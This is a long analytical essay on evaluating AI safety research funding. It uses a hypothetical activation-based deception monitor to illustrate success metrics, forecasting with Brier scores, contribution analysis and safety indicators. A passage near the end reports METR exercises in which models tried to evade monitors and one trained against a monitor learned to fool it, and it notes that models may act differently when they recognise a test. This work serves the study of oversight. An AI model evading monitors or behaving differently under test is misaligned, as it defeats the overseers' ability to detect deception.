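The Project Management Institute (PMI), an American professional body, tried to reduce success to a single judgement. *Reframing Project Success* (2024) describes PMI's survey of nearly 10,000 people in 139 countries and almost 100 interviews, from which PMI derived the definition that successful projects "deliver value that was worth the effort and expense". Under a longer version, quoted in Gasik's *Some Notes on the PMI “Maximizing Project Success” Document*, success depends on perception, and the intended beneficiaries, other stakeholders and the project's participants must broadly agree that they saw such value.

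PMI's measure is the Net Project Success Score. As Walker (2026), in *Project Success*, explains, people rate a recently completed project from 0 to 10 for whether its value was worth the effort and expense. Ratings of 9 and 10 count as successes and ratings from 0 to 6 as failures. Ratings of 7 and 8 count as neither, but they remain in the total. Then

score = percentage of successes − percentage of failures.

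In 2024, PMI classed 48% of projects as successes and 12% as failures, for a score of 36 (48 − 12). PMI (2025) surveyed more than 5,800 people and reported 50% successes and 13% failures for the following year, for a score of 37 (50 − 13). The one-point rise does not show that successes and failures both became slightly more common.

Very different sets of projects can have the same score. The score is 36 if 36% of projects succeed and none fail, but also if 68% succeed and 32% fail. A safety funder would want to know which had happened, especially if the failures included tools that gave developers false confidence.

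The success rate also depends heavily on how success is defined. Eggleton and colleagues cite a 2015 APM figure that 80% of projects did not fully meet their planned objectives. PMI's more positive results do not necessarily mean that projects have improved, because a project can miss part of its plan and still seem worth the money.

PMI also reports that projects with a system for measuring performance scored 45 on average, compared with 6 for projects without one. Measurement may help managers make better decisions, but well-run organisations may also be more likely to measure performance, and people who have seen evidence of progress may rate a project more highly.

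In later research, PMI recommends four behaviours, including to "manage perceptions" by shaping what stakeholders understand and building their trust. Projects showing none of the four had a net score of 27, while those consistently showing all four scored 94. Because the score measures perceptions, persuasion could account for part of the difference. PMI's announcement also described success rates as more than tripling, but these figures are net scores, not success rates. A net score of 27 is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 27% to about 63%.

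### Asking the people who can see the benefit

Suppose 20 people rate version A of the monitor programme. Of the ten from the laboratory or the funder, eight give it a 9 or 10, one a 7, and one a 5. Of the ten engineers at the developers, three give it a 9 or 10, two an 8, and five a 6 or less. The score from the laboratory and funder is 80 − 10 = 70, the engineers' score is 30 − 50 = −20, and the combined score is 55 − 30 = 25. A manager could raise the combined score by inviting more of her own colleagues to respond.

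The engineers' score is still worth having, because they know whether the monitor slows down their model, whether it is hard to install, and whether its warnings arrive in a form that reviewers can use. Their ratings would have revealed version A's main weakness within weeks of a trial, long before anyone could measure a change in risk. In this respect, PMI is sensible to give heavy weight to the customer's view of value, because stakeholders can judge whether a tool is useful to known users, and a safety tool that its users find useless is unlikely to protect anyone.

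Members of the public, by contrast, may never know that a programme protected them. If the monitor stops a deceptive model from corrupting a hospital's records, the patients who would have received the wrong treatment don't learn that they were in danger, and nobody can identify them to ask whether the programme was worth $12 million. Even the developer may notice only the false alarms it handles each day and conclude that its models are honest. Atkinson reproduces a scheme of five gaps that can leave a project's customer disappointed. The last is the gap between what the team delivers and what the customer perceives. When the team prevents a harm, the customer can perceive almost nothing of what it delivered.

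The interests of developers and the public can diverge even when both understand the tool. In a million answers, 100 of them deceptive, the monitor's original setting catches 93 of the deceptive ones and flags about 10,000 honest ones. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 60 and flags 1,000 honest answers, and each review costs $2. The stricter threshold saves the developer about $18,000 but lets 33 more deceptive answers through. The developer's engineers could reasonably rate it higher, because the developer pays for every review while other people may suffer much of the damage from a missed deception.

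A representative survey of the public could show how much protection people want and what they would give up for it. That would help in choosing the monitor's setting, but it would not show whether the monitor had provided any protection.

Stanisław Gasik, who studies government projects, raises related objections to relying on satisfaction. Gasik (2024) argues that citizens' satisfaction cannot be the final criterion for every public project, and notes that a new law may take months or years to show its effects. Criticising PMI's definition, he cites the 2022 World Cup in Qatar, which was a success for organisers, players and fans, although thousands of migrant workers reportedly died during the preparations. He adds that moving work to places with weaker labour protection can make a project look like better value because it cuts costs. PMI's definition includes "other stakeholders", but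 their views can be counted only if they are alive, identifiable and in the sample.

### Dimensions for safety research

Cost, time and quality can still be used to judge the team running an AI safety research programme. Atkinson's criteria for the system and Shenhar's impact on the customer also apply, as long as the customer is the person who uses the tool and not the person who paid for it. The OECD's criteria of relevance, coherence, effectiveness, efficiency and sustainability need hardly any adjustment, and coherence is the only dimension in these schemes that deals directly with duplicated work.

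For AI safety research, business success and impact need to be redefined as risk reduction. The criterion "preparing for the future" should cover gains to the whole field, including rival laboratories. PMI's score can serve as an early user survey if the evaluator asks users about usefulness and reports each group's answers separately. Green efficacy can be adapted to check for harm to people outside the project, with the monitor's electricity use counted as a cost.

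Profits, contractors' earnings, supplier satisfaction and effects on the local economy should not count as measures of success for AI safety research, because none of them indicates whether AI systems do less damage. Staff retention matters to the laboratory's next project but is not evidence that this one succeeded. Agreement among stakeholders should not be the final measure either, because a monitor that misses most deception in real use can satisfy everyone until the deception is discovered.

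## Tracing research to its benefits and forecasting each step

A funder may define success for the monitor programme as developers using the tool and deceptive models doing less damage. In month 12, however, she can examine only a half-built detector. To tell whether the programme is on course, she needs a written account of how the detector should lead to those outcomes, with steps she can check as they fall due.

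### Three ways to set out the steps

A *theory of change* describes the steps by which activities should lead to the intended result, and the assumptions behind those steps. It is usually a diagram with a page or two of text. Planners normally work backwards from the result, asking at each stage what would have to happen first. The diagram can include events outside the team's control, such as a new law or a rival's product.

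A *logical framework* condenses the plan into a table. The US Agency for International Development began using it around 1970, and aid agencies still use it. The four rows are activities, outputs, purpose (the change the outputs should bring about among users) and goal (the wider benefit). For each row, the planner fills in a description, an indicator, the source of evidence for it, and the assumptions that must hold for that row to lead to the next.

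For the monitor, the purpose might be for developers to screen important answers for deception. The indicator would be the share of those answers that the monitor scores, with the developers' logs as evidence. One assumption is that reviewers have the authority to stop an answer. A funder can compare sixty such tables quickly, but the format has little room for side effects or two routes to the same result.

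A *benefits map*, used in programme management in business and government, links each output to the changes people must make to use it, and those changes to the benefits. Every benefit has an owner responsible for achieving it, a baseline (the level before the programme), a measure and a date.

A theory of change is the most useful of the three for finding weak reasoning, and a team should write it first. The benefits map adds a named person outside the research laboratory who has agreed to use the result, which the laboratory can easily forget to include.

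### The monitor programme's chain

The steps from research to changed practice at a developer might run as follows:

1. The team collects deceptive and honest answers and trains a detector on them. This assumes that the deception in the collection resembles deception in real use.
2. The detector catches 90% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. This assumes that a model's activations carry a usable sign of deception.
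3. Tests on unfamiliar model families persuade a developer to try the tool. This assumes that the developer accepts those tests as evidence about its own newer models.
4. The developer installs the monitor on a live model. This assumes that the tool is fast and cheap enough, and that the developer has access to the activations.
5. Reviewers read the flagged answers and stop the deceptive ones. This assumes that false alarms are rare enough for reviewers to keep paying attention.
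6. The developer makes the check a condition of putting a model to serious use. This assumes that managers keep to the rule when a release is running late.

A chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely to succeed as a whole. If each of the six steps has a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

The manager can also use the list to decide what to check before the team builds anything. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, fewer than one warning in a hundred will be correct, so the assumption in step 5 probably fails. Cutting false alarms to one in 10,000 honest answers would make about half of the warnings correct, if the detector still caught as many deceptive answers. The monitor's original specification therefore allowed too many false alarms for its purpose.

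The benefits map starts where the developer installs the tool. With invented figures, it might look like this:

| Benefit | Owner | Baseline | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer screens important answers for deception | Developer's head of safety | 0% of answers | Share of answers that the monitor scores | Month 42 |
| Reviewers stop deceptive answers | Head of the review team | 15% of planted answers | Share stopped in a quarterly drill | Month 48 |
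| Release decisions take deception into account | Chair of the release committee | None of the last four releases | Share of releases with a recorded decision on the monitor's results | Month 54 |
| The detector works on new models | Maintainer at the laboratory | No arrangement for retraining | Catch rate within 30 days of each new model | Month 60 |

In the drill, an evaluator mixes known deceptive answers with the real ones, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. The evaluator has to run the first drill before the developer installs the monitor, because nobody can reconstruct the 15% baseline later.

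All four dates fall after the grant ends in month 36, so the funder has to set aside money for somebody to collect the figures. A fuller map would also list the burdens on the developer, such as reviewers' time, and name an owner for them.

### Contribution analysis

Suppose a developer adds a deception check to its release rules in month 48. The funder wants to know whether the programme influenced that decision, but she has no control group. Only a few companies could use the monitor, and those that agreed to try it were probably already the most worried about deception.

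Research funders commonly have trouble measuring the effects of their programmes. In its evaluation strategy, DSIT (2025), then Britain's science and technology department, gave three reasons for this difficulty. Funders choose the few most promising proposals, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Benefits can take decades to appear. The links between programmes and outcomes are indirect, and discoveries build on one another, so it is hard to credit a breakthrough to a single source of funding.

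The Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed *contribution analysis* around 2000 for cases where an experiment is impractical. An evaluator using it takes the theory of change, preferably the version written before the grant, and gathers evidence on whether each step happened and each assumption held. She then looks for other explanations of the result, such as a new regulation, an accident or a rival's tool. She writes the most convincing account of the programme's contribution, invites sceptics to criticise it, and collects more evidence where it is weakest.

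Evidence that a programme made a difference is strong if the evaluator would be unlikely to find it otherwise. For example, suppose she starts with even odds that the programme influenced the new release rule (all figures are invented). She then finds the programme's code in the developer's system. She would expect this in 70% of cases with influence and 5% without, so the probability of influence rises to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.025), or about 93%. If she instead finds only a letter of thanks, which she would expect in 90% of cases with influence and 60% without, the probability rises to just 60%.

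A contribution analysis can support the claim that the programme helped, but it does not show how much. It also gives little help in estimating c, the chance that an equivalent tool would have arrived anyway. A developer that copied the programme's code, for example, might otherwise have bought a rival's monitor a year later. The evaluator can ask the engineers what they would have done without the code. Their answers are useful, but people are poor at judging what they would otherwise have done, and they may give too much credit to a laboratory they like.

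The method also makes it easy for evaluators to find a flattering story, especially if the laboratory pays them. One protection is to agree before the grant what evidence would count against the programme's influence, such as an internal plan, written before the programme began, to monitor activations.

### A probability for each indicator

The funder can check forecasts earlier than she can commission a contribution analysis. Before she sends any money, she and the team agree in writing on a handful of indicators, and the team puts a probability on each. Once a year they score every indicator that has come due, including the failures.

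Suppose the monitor team's proposal describes four impressive results. When the funder asks for probabilities, the team gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. These add up to 1.8, so the team expects to achieve fewer than two of the four. A reader who took the proposal as a promise of all four would have been misled, perhaps unintentionally.

Probabilities also expose targets that are too safe. If a team is 95% sure of holding ten meetings with developers and 95% sure of publishing two papers, the funder should ask whether either would matter. Some near-certain results are valuable, so a high probability is only a reason to look more closely. The written list of targets also stops a team from attempting eight things and reporting only the one that worked.

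The *Brier score* measures how close the forecasts came to the results. For each forecast, take the probability p and the result y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. With invented indicators and results, the monitor team's score would be:

| Indicator | Forecast | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its target on two unfamiliar model families by month 36 | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
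| Two developers run it on live models by month 42 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| One developer writes it into its release rules by month 48 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.49 |
| Another organisation takes over maintenance by month 48 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.205 |

Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, so the team did slightly better. But four forecasts are almost no evidence of whether the team is *calibrated*, meaning that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The team gave only one event a 30% chance. If the developer had not changed its release rules, the score would have been 0.105, about half as large. Even a perfectly calibrated team making these four forecasts would score worse than 0.25 about 36% of the time, if the results are independent.

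A team gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. If the true probability is q and the team reports p, its expected score is worse by (p − q)². However, a team applying for a grant has a stronger reason to sound confident, because the grant comes years before the score. A funder can weaken that incentive by showing that it will fund long shots, and by looking at a team's past forecasts when the team applies again.

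She should not rank teams by their Brier scores, because a team can score well by choosing trivial targets. A team that makes ten forecasts of 0.95, all of which come true, scores 0.0025, far better than the monitor team, even if all ten targets were trivial.

### What two funders learned from their forecasts

Open Philanthropy has tried forecasting on a larger scale, though its own staff made the predictions instead of its grantees. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed 2,850 forecasts that staff had attached to grants. They included a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides Britain, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. By March 2022, 1,345 forecasts had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

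The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predicted events had happened, so answering 50% every time would again have scored 0.25. The improvement looks small, but the score combines two different skills:

score = calibration error − resolution + variation in the results.

*Resolution* measures how well forecasters separate events that will happen from those that won't. Prieto put it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. As the variation in the results was also about 0.25, the calibration error works out at only about 0.004. The staff knew roughly how confident to be, but they were not very good at telling which predictions would come true. One explanation Prieto reports is that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and better resolution would take research they may not have time for.

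Only eight predictions were made with more than 90% confidence. Slightly more than half of them came true, which suggests serious overconfidence, but eight is too few to be sure. Even 40 forecasts leave a good deal of doubt. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 40 predictions at 70% confidence, between about 58% and 82% of them will come true nine times out of ten.

Prieto also warns that the people who made the forecasts usually scored them too, so they may have settled ambiguous cases in their own favour. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, often because staff were waiting until a grant came up for renewal. The scored forecasts may therefore differ from the rest.

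GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) describes a similar exercise at a charity evaluator that mostly recommends global health programmes. Of the 660 forecasts its researchers made from 2021 to 2023, 198 had known outcomes. The researchers had been slightly too pessimistic about events they considered unlikely and slightly too optimistic about those they considered likely.

GiveWell could not score some forecasts on time because they concerned analyses it had not yet done. For example, it predicted a 60% chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023, but by then it did not have enough new data to update the estimate. The monitor's funder would also be unable to score its forecasts on time if nobody ran the quarterly drills.

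Neither funder has shown that forecasting led it to make better grants. The records show that a funder can collect hundreds of forecasts at little cost, and that it needs about that many to learn much about its own judgement. Scoring a single grant with four indicators is still worthwhile, mainly because the team and the funder have to say in advance what they expect.

### How AI safety funders assess grants

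Critics of the large AI safety funders, including rejected applicants, complain that grantmakers rely on informal judgement. The critics say funders publish broad considerations without weights and send rejections without scores, so applicants cannot tell what would have been good enough. Rejected applicants are not neutral, but some funders have published enough about their methods for others to check the complaint.

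The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Our grantmaking process* puts theory of change first among its criteria. The others include an applicant's track record, what they could do with extra money, what the fund might learn from the grant, and effects on the wider field. The fund also screens for harms, such as speeding up AI progress or making a dangerous system look safe. One grantmaker investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other grantmakers may add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of about 2.5 to 3.

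This is more structured than the critics suggest, but they have a point about the single score. Two grantmakers can both give a 3, one because she believes the theory of change and the other because he admires the applicant. Separate scores for each criterion would show the difference. The fund is also willing to support a project with a vague theory of change if the project seems good enough otherwise, which is reasonable for exploratory research but makes the project harder to judge later. The steps the fund describes end with payment and include no check on whether the theory of change was right.

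The Alignment Project, Britain's fund for alignment research, has more formal rules. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal must pass on each of relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity, so strength in one cannot make up for failure in another. A member of the institute's staff helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals but does not sit on the panel that assesses them.

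The funders pay monthly in arrears if the team reports on its milestones. The team's final report must cover outcomes as well as findings, and include any impact assessment the funders require. But the funders accept deliverables such as papers, code, experiments and prototypes, so a team can complete its grant without anyone having used its work. This is probably unavoidable when many of the projects last less than two years.

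The X-Risk Sheet, an early template for linking research to risk, is a 15-item questionnaire that Hendrycks and Mazeika designed in 2022 for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Eight items concern the work's effect on future AI systems, including which hazards it addresses directly, which wider factors it affects, such as safety culture, and whether the results are fragile. Six concern the balance between safety and general capability, including one where researchers describe how their work could hasten harm, and the last is for anything else.

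The monitor team would have to tick the box for human unreliability, because the tool depends on reviewers, and probably the one for competitive pressures, because it slows down answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat any single answer as decisive, but the ticks correspond to weak steps in the monitor's chain. A funder could turn the ticks into indicators, such as the monitor adding less than 5% to response times by month 18. She would have to supply the baselines, dates, owners and probabilities herself, since the sheet has no place for them.

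DSIT's evaluation strategy covered the stage after the grant. The department expected evaluation to take about 1 to 10% of a programme's budget, which for the monitor programme would be between $120,000 and $1.2 million. Programmes above £40 million that required its investment committee's approval also needed a steering group to challenge the evaluation. At about £27 million, the Alignment Project would fall below that threshold.

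In July 2026 the government announced a plan to scrap DSIT, the department behind the strategy, and divide up its work, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* states that responsibility for the AI Security Institute moves to the Cabinet Office. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities would create uncertainty and a loss of focus. A benefits map is exposed to the same risks when the owner of a benefit changes jobs or their department closes, so it is safer to name a post and a successor than a person alone.

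### Turning "minimise surprise" into indicators

The AI Security Institute was founded as the AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI" (DSIT, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, 2023). It would test advanced models, do safety research and share information. DSIT hoped the tests would give early warning of the worst risks, but did not want the institute to certify any system as safe.

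*Our First Year*, by the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models, which is a count of outputs. It also reported a valuable outcome: other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, the institute's testing software. Neither result shows whether advances in AI surprised officials any less.

Surprise is easier to measure than it sounds, because people are surprised when events to which they gave a low probability happen. An evaluator could ask a group of officials to forecast what AI systems will be able to do in six months' time, once before they read the institute's briefing and once afterwards. If the briefing is useful, the second set of forecasts will have a better Brier score. The officials' first answers serve as a rough counterfactual. With invented targets and probabilities, the institute's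 indicators for a year might be:

| Indicator | Probability |
|---|---|
| Officials' average Brier score on 20 questions improves by at least 0.03 after they read the briefings | 0.6 |
| Officials had a written warning of at least eight of the year's ten most dangerous new abilities 30 days before public release | 0.4 |
| The responsible department recorded a decision within 60 days of at least half of the warnings | 0.3 |

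The forecasting questions cannot cover advances that nobody has thought of, and the institute exists partly to warn of unexpected advances. The warning indicator partly fills this gap if outside experts compile the list of abilities at the end of the year. The response indicator is there because a government can see a danger coming and still do nothing.

The institute's stated aim has changed more than once. Ilott and Leung described the mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI. But DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), the notice of a £5 million research contract, still used the wording about minimising surprise in July 2025. (DSIT weighted bids 70% on quality, 20% on price and 10% on social value, so explicit weights are possible in this field, at least for judging bids.) The AI Security Institute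 now says it aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. This aim is closer to what a research body can control, but it is a weaker target, because the institute could supply an excellent understanding that no minister uses. It could hardly claim to have minimised surprise if events kept surprising ministers.

### Burden, precision and shared credit

Grantees often object that this work takes time away from research, a concern that is much stronger for small grants than for large ones, where it is weak. On a large grant, a team that has already thought about its users can draw up a few indicators in a day and score them in less, and it should want to know the answers for its own sake. The Alignment Project's grants start at £50,000, and 1% of that is £500, which would not pay for any contribution analysis. For a grant that small, two indicators and a short conversation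 a year later would be enough.

False precision hardly matters for a single forecast. Nobody knows whether a developer has a 30% or a 40% chance of adopting a tool, but by the formula above, an error of ten percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by just 0.01. Errors matter more when a planner multiplies probabilities along a chain. If each of the monitor's six steps has a probability of 0.7, the chance of reaching the end is about 12%, and with 0.9 it is about 53%. The team should therefore also forecast the final step directly. If that forecast is far from the product of the step probabilities, the team has probably misjudged one of the steps.

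Theories of change also go out of date. A team could spend two years building a detector for one kind of model and find that developers have moved to another kind whose activations the detector cannot read. The funder should expect to revise the theory, perhaps once a year and whenever a major new type of model appears. But she should keep the original and still score its forecasts. Otherwise a team can rewrite the theory to match whatever happened, and nobody will learn that the first version was wrong.

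Assigning credit is the hardest of these problems. Three laboratories may have worked with the developer that changed its release rules, and each may report the change as its own achievement. If the new rules reduced risk by 0.2 percentage points, a funder who supported all three and added up their claims would count a reduction of 0.6 points. Forecasts avoid part of this problem because they concern whether the developer changes its rules, not who persuades it. That may be enough if the funder only wants to know whether the group succeeded. To choose which laboratory to fund again, she needs a contribution analysis that covers all three, and it may show only that the developer would not have acted without at least two of them.

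## Measuring protection against events that have not happened

The monitor programme succeeds if it prevents damage. In the earlier example, the risk of serious damage from undetected deception was 2% over three years, and version B of the programme lowered it to 1.8%. The chance of avoiding such damage for three years is therefore 98% without the programme and 98.2% with it, so if no damage occurs, the funder learns almost nothing about whether the programme helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, she would have to observe about 73,000 three-year periods with the programme and as many without it.

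People who guard nuclear materials or run chemical plants have the same difficulty, so they measure the protection as well as the harm. For example, they check whether alarms work and what staff do when somebody tests the defences.

### Missiles and miles of border

In 1991 the United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program to help the collapsing Soviet Union and its successor states secure and dismantle their weapons. Its early progress was easy to count. The National Academy of Sciences' *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012) reproduces a scorecard from January 2011 listing 7,599 strategic nuclear warheads deactivated, 791 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 32 submarines dismantled. Nobody can launch or steal a destroyed missile, so each count measured part of what the programme was meant to achieve.

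The programme later began building other countries' capacity to detect and respond to weapons threats, for example by training border guards and improving disease laboratories. Some national security officials and legislators doubted that the biological work, which overlapped with public health, belonged in a defence budget. Managers and the legislators who funded the programme also wanted timely feedback. Congress therefore told the Department of Defense to develop measures of impact and effectiveness, and to have the Academy review them.

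The department measured border security partly by the miles of border it had improved and the number of people it had trained. The National Academy of Sciences objected that not all miles carry the same risk. Some stretches are impassable, others contain well-used smuggling routes, and smugglers can move to wherever the border is weakest. A count of improved miles also means little without knowing how many miles needed improving.

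The department could not see the result of its training at Russian nuclear storage sites at all. Its staff trained the operators' instructors elsewhere and had no access to the sites. A laboratory that trains a developer's reviewers is in a similar position if the developer won't let anyone watch them work.

A measure can also make a good decision look like a failure. The department had planned to build a new laboratory in Ukraine for dangerous pathogens, but worried about the cost and proposed using an upgraded existing building instead. The National Academy of Sciences points out that a measure of progress on the new building would have shown none, even though Ukraine might get a working laboratory sooner and find it easier to maintain.

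The review concluded that a programme could "successfully accomplish what is easily measurable and still fail in the engagement", but it does not estimate how often this happens.

### Four kinds of measure

The Academy classifies measures as direct or proxy, and as natural or constructed. A *direct* measure records progress towards the objective itself, unlike a proxy. A *natural* measure uses a scale people already share, such as weight or a count of missile silos, while a *constructed* measure uses one that somebody has designed, such as a five-star rating for car safety.

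The Academy values directness more than a natural scale, so its order of preference is as follows, with examples for the monitor programme.

| Preference | Kind of measure | Example for the monitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct, natural | Number of times a year that undetected deception causes serious damage | Almost always zero, with or without the monitor |
| 2 | Direct, constructed | Severity of each known case of deception, from 0 (no effect) to 4 (serious damage) | Covers only the cases that somebody finds |
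| 3 | Natural proxy | Share of planted deceptive answers that reviewers stop | Planted answers may be easier to spot than real ones |
| 4 | Constructed proxy | Rating of the developer's review procedures from 1 to 5 | Good procedures on paper may not lead to good reviewing |

If an objective has no direct, natural measure, the Academy advises breaking it into smaller tasks that might have one. If that fails, it recommends constructing a direct scale, and using proxies only as a last resort.

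However, the measure at the top of the list can be the least useful when the harm is rare. The Academy says a good measure should also respond to what the programme does, and a count that is nearly always zero hardly responds. The monitor's funder should still record serious damage, because a single case would be important news, but she will learn more each quarter from the planted answers in the third row.

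Constructed scales need careful definitions. From 2004 the US Border Patrol graded each stretch of border on five levels, from "controlled" down to "remote/low activity", and one assessment placed 873 miles of the south-western border in the top two. The grades combined the resources in place with the probability of catching someone, so a stretch might have moved up just by getting more equipment, even if as many people got through as before. The Border Patrol's chief called the measure outdated and said the agency was replacing it. The levels of the monitor's severity scale should therefore describe what happened to people and systems, not how much the developer spent on protection.

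A proxy measure needs an explanation of why it should move with the objective. Border guards almost never encounter smuggled nuclear material, so border services judge their controls by ordinary smuggling. The Academy mentions Ukraine's interception of a load of frozen chicken legs. It thought such a seizure could be good evidence for a programme against weapons of mass destruction, provided somebody explained the connection. Similarly, a monitor that catches a model lying about whether it ran a calculation may also catch a more dangerous lie, but the team has to explain why the two lies should look alike in the model's activations.

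### Starting from the threat

The National Academy of Sciences found that the department's report did not explain how its capacity-building programmes were supposed to reduce threats. It recommended developing measures in this order:

1. State the programme's objectives and their link to a threat.
2. Agree on compatible objectives with the partner country.
3. Identify the capacity the partner needs.
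4. Set objectives for that capacity.
5. Choose measures, with baselines, milestones and a source for each figure.
6. Rank the measures by importance.
7. Build the measurement into the work, with exercises where suitable.
8. Evaluate the results, both independently and with the partner.
9. Use the evaluation in later decisions.

For the monitor programme, the partner is a developer and the threat is undetected deception. The developer's reviewers need the capacity to recognise deceptive answers in time to stop them. One suitable measure is the share of planted deceptive answers they stop, with a baseline of 15% from the first drill. The Academy also recommends setting a minimum, below which the project has failed, and a more ambitious goal. These might be 40% and 70%.

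Measures come in only at the fifth step. A team that began with the figures it already had would probably have chosen the detector's laboratory catch rate and left the reviewers out. Starting from available data also tends to produce long lists of measures. The department had 49 for its biological programme and gave them all equal weight. The Academy thought that about 11 would be enough, partly because two constructed measures could replace 20 proxies for safety and security procedures.

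### Exercises

Of those 49 measures, 23 could produce a result only if a dangerous disease broke out. An exercise can simulate an outbreak, and the department used exercises to test whole disease-detection systems in countries such as Georgia and Kazakhstan. Participants had to recognise an illness in people or animals, collect samples and get them to the right laboratory, make a diagnosis, report it, and destroy or secure the pathogen. This could reveal failures between the parts of the system that inspecting each part separately would miss, such as a sample never reaching a laboratory able to test it.

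The reason exercises help with rare harms is simple:

probability of damage = probability of a dangerous event × probability that the defences fail when it occurs.

An exercise measures the last term before the event happens. Suppose a developer plants 100 deceptive answers among its ordinary traffic and reviewers stop 45 of them (invented figures). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 55%, clearly above the 15% baseline. If only one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the developer would have to examine about a million ordinary answers to find 100 real examples. The exercise does not measure how often models deceive, so the funder still has to estimate that separately.

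People also tend to do better in an exercise than in an unplanned event. Preparation for the disease exercises took about a year, and the department and its contractors worked to help the countries pass, so the results showed what a well-prepared system could do. The Academy suggests unannounced tests of randomly chosen parts of a system as another option, and prefers exercises designed by outsiders. The developer's drills should likewise be unannounced, and the person who plants the answers should not work for the team that built the detector.

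An opponent that adapts is harder to simulate. *Progress Report* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes exercises for automated monitors that read what a model writes. In one, a model solved an advanced problem in one science while trying to convince the monitor that it was working in another. Monitors that could see the model's written reasoning were highly effective when the model needed to reason to complete the task, largely because it nearly always wrote down its plan to evade them. But a small model trained directly against a monitor could learn to fool it. The monitor programme's tool reads activations instead of text, so METR's results do not show how well it would do, but they are a reason to test it against a model that has had the chance to practise evading it. Even then, a model that recognises the test may behave differently outside it.

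### Leading and lagging indicators

Exercises happen a few times a year, and protection can decay between them. Chemical companies watch for this with two kinds of indicator, described in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide that Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, wrote with the industry. A *leading indicator* comes from routine checks that people are carrying out the important safety activities as intended. A *lagging indicator* shows that a desired safety outcome has failed. The failure counts even if nobody is hurt, provided it involves a significant defence against a major accident.

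HSE recommends using both leading and lagging indicators for every important control, which it calls "dual assurance". Its worked example is a site that stores flammable and toxic liquids in tanks. For inspection and maintenance, the lagging indicator is the number of unexpected leaks caused by equipment failure. The leading indicators are the percentage of safety-critical equipment that works to specification when tested and the percentage of repairs completed on time.

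The indicators HSE rejected are just as useful for AI. It left out the share of inspections completed on schedule because the share of equipment that works is closer to the desired outcome. It also left out fires caused by faulty electrical equipment, since these should be so rare that counting them would be of little benefit. For the monitor, the equivalents might look like this, with invented thresholds for action:

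| Indicator | Kind | Measure at the developer | Senior managers step in when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested safeguards | Leading | Share of safeguards that have passed a test on the current model, counting untested ones as failures | The share falls below 100% |
| Time to fix a flaw | Leading | Share of known flaws still open after 30 days | The share exceeds 5% |
| Near misses | Lagging | Deceptive answers that got past the monitor and that another check stopped | There is one serious case, or three minor ones in a month |
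| Incidents | Lagging | Deceptive answers that caused damage | There is any case |

HSE wants the management team, not the person responsible for the activity, to set these thresholds, and expects somebody to follow up every breach. The measure for flaws counts those still open because an average repair time can leave them out. If engineers fix nine flaws in five days each and leave a tenth open for 200 days, the average time for completed repairs is still five days.

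Companies can also learn when leading and lagging indicators disagree. If the leading indicators are good but the lagging one is poor, HSE concludes that the control probably does not work. In the opposite case, it concludes that the company is probably measuring the wrong activities. The second conclusion is risky for rare harms, because the company may have been lucky. A developer that leaves half its safeguards untested for a year without an incident should not conclude that testing is unimportant. Counting near misses helps, because they occur more often than damage and so provide more data for the lagging indicator.

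Specialists disagree on whether near misses are leading or lagging indicators. They are lagging under HSE's definition, but the National Academies, describing guidance from the American industry body CCPS, include them among leading metrics. Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, calls the distinction problematic. Whether somebody investigates each near miss matters more than which label a developer chooses.

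A more serious mistake is to track the wrong kind of accident. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that a company cannot tell whether a major process failure is developing from how often injuries keep its staff off work. An AI developer could make the same mistake by counting offensive or inaccurate answers, which are common and easy to report. A fall in the number of such answers would not show that its models had become less likely to deceive their overseers.

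### How many clean trials are enough?

Testers often report that a safeguard has never failed. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they tried it. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

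If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a rate below 1%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

The 95% describes how demanding the test is. A safeguard that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. The 95% is not the probability that a safeguard with a clean record is good enough, because that also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

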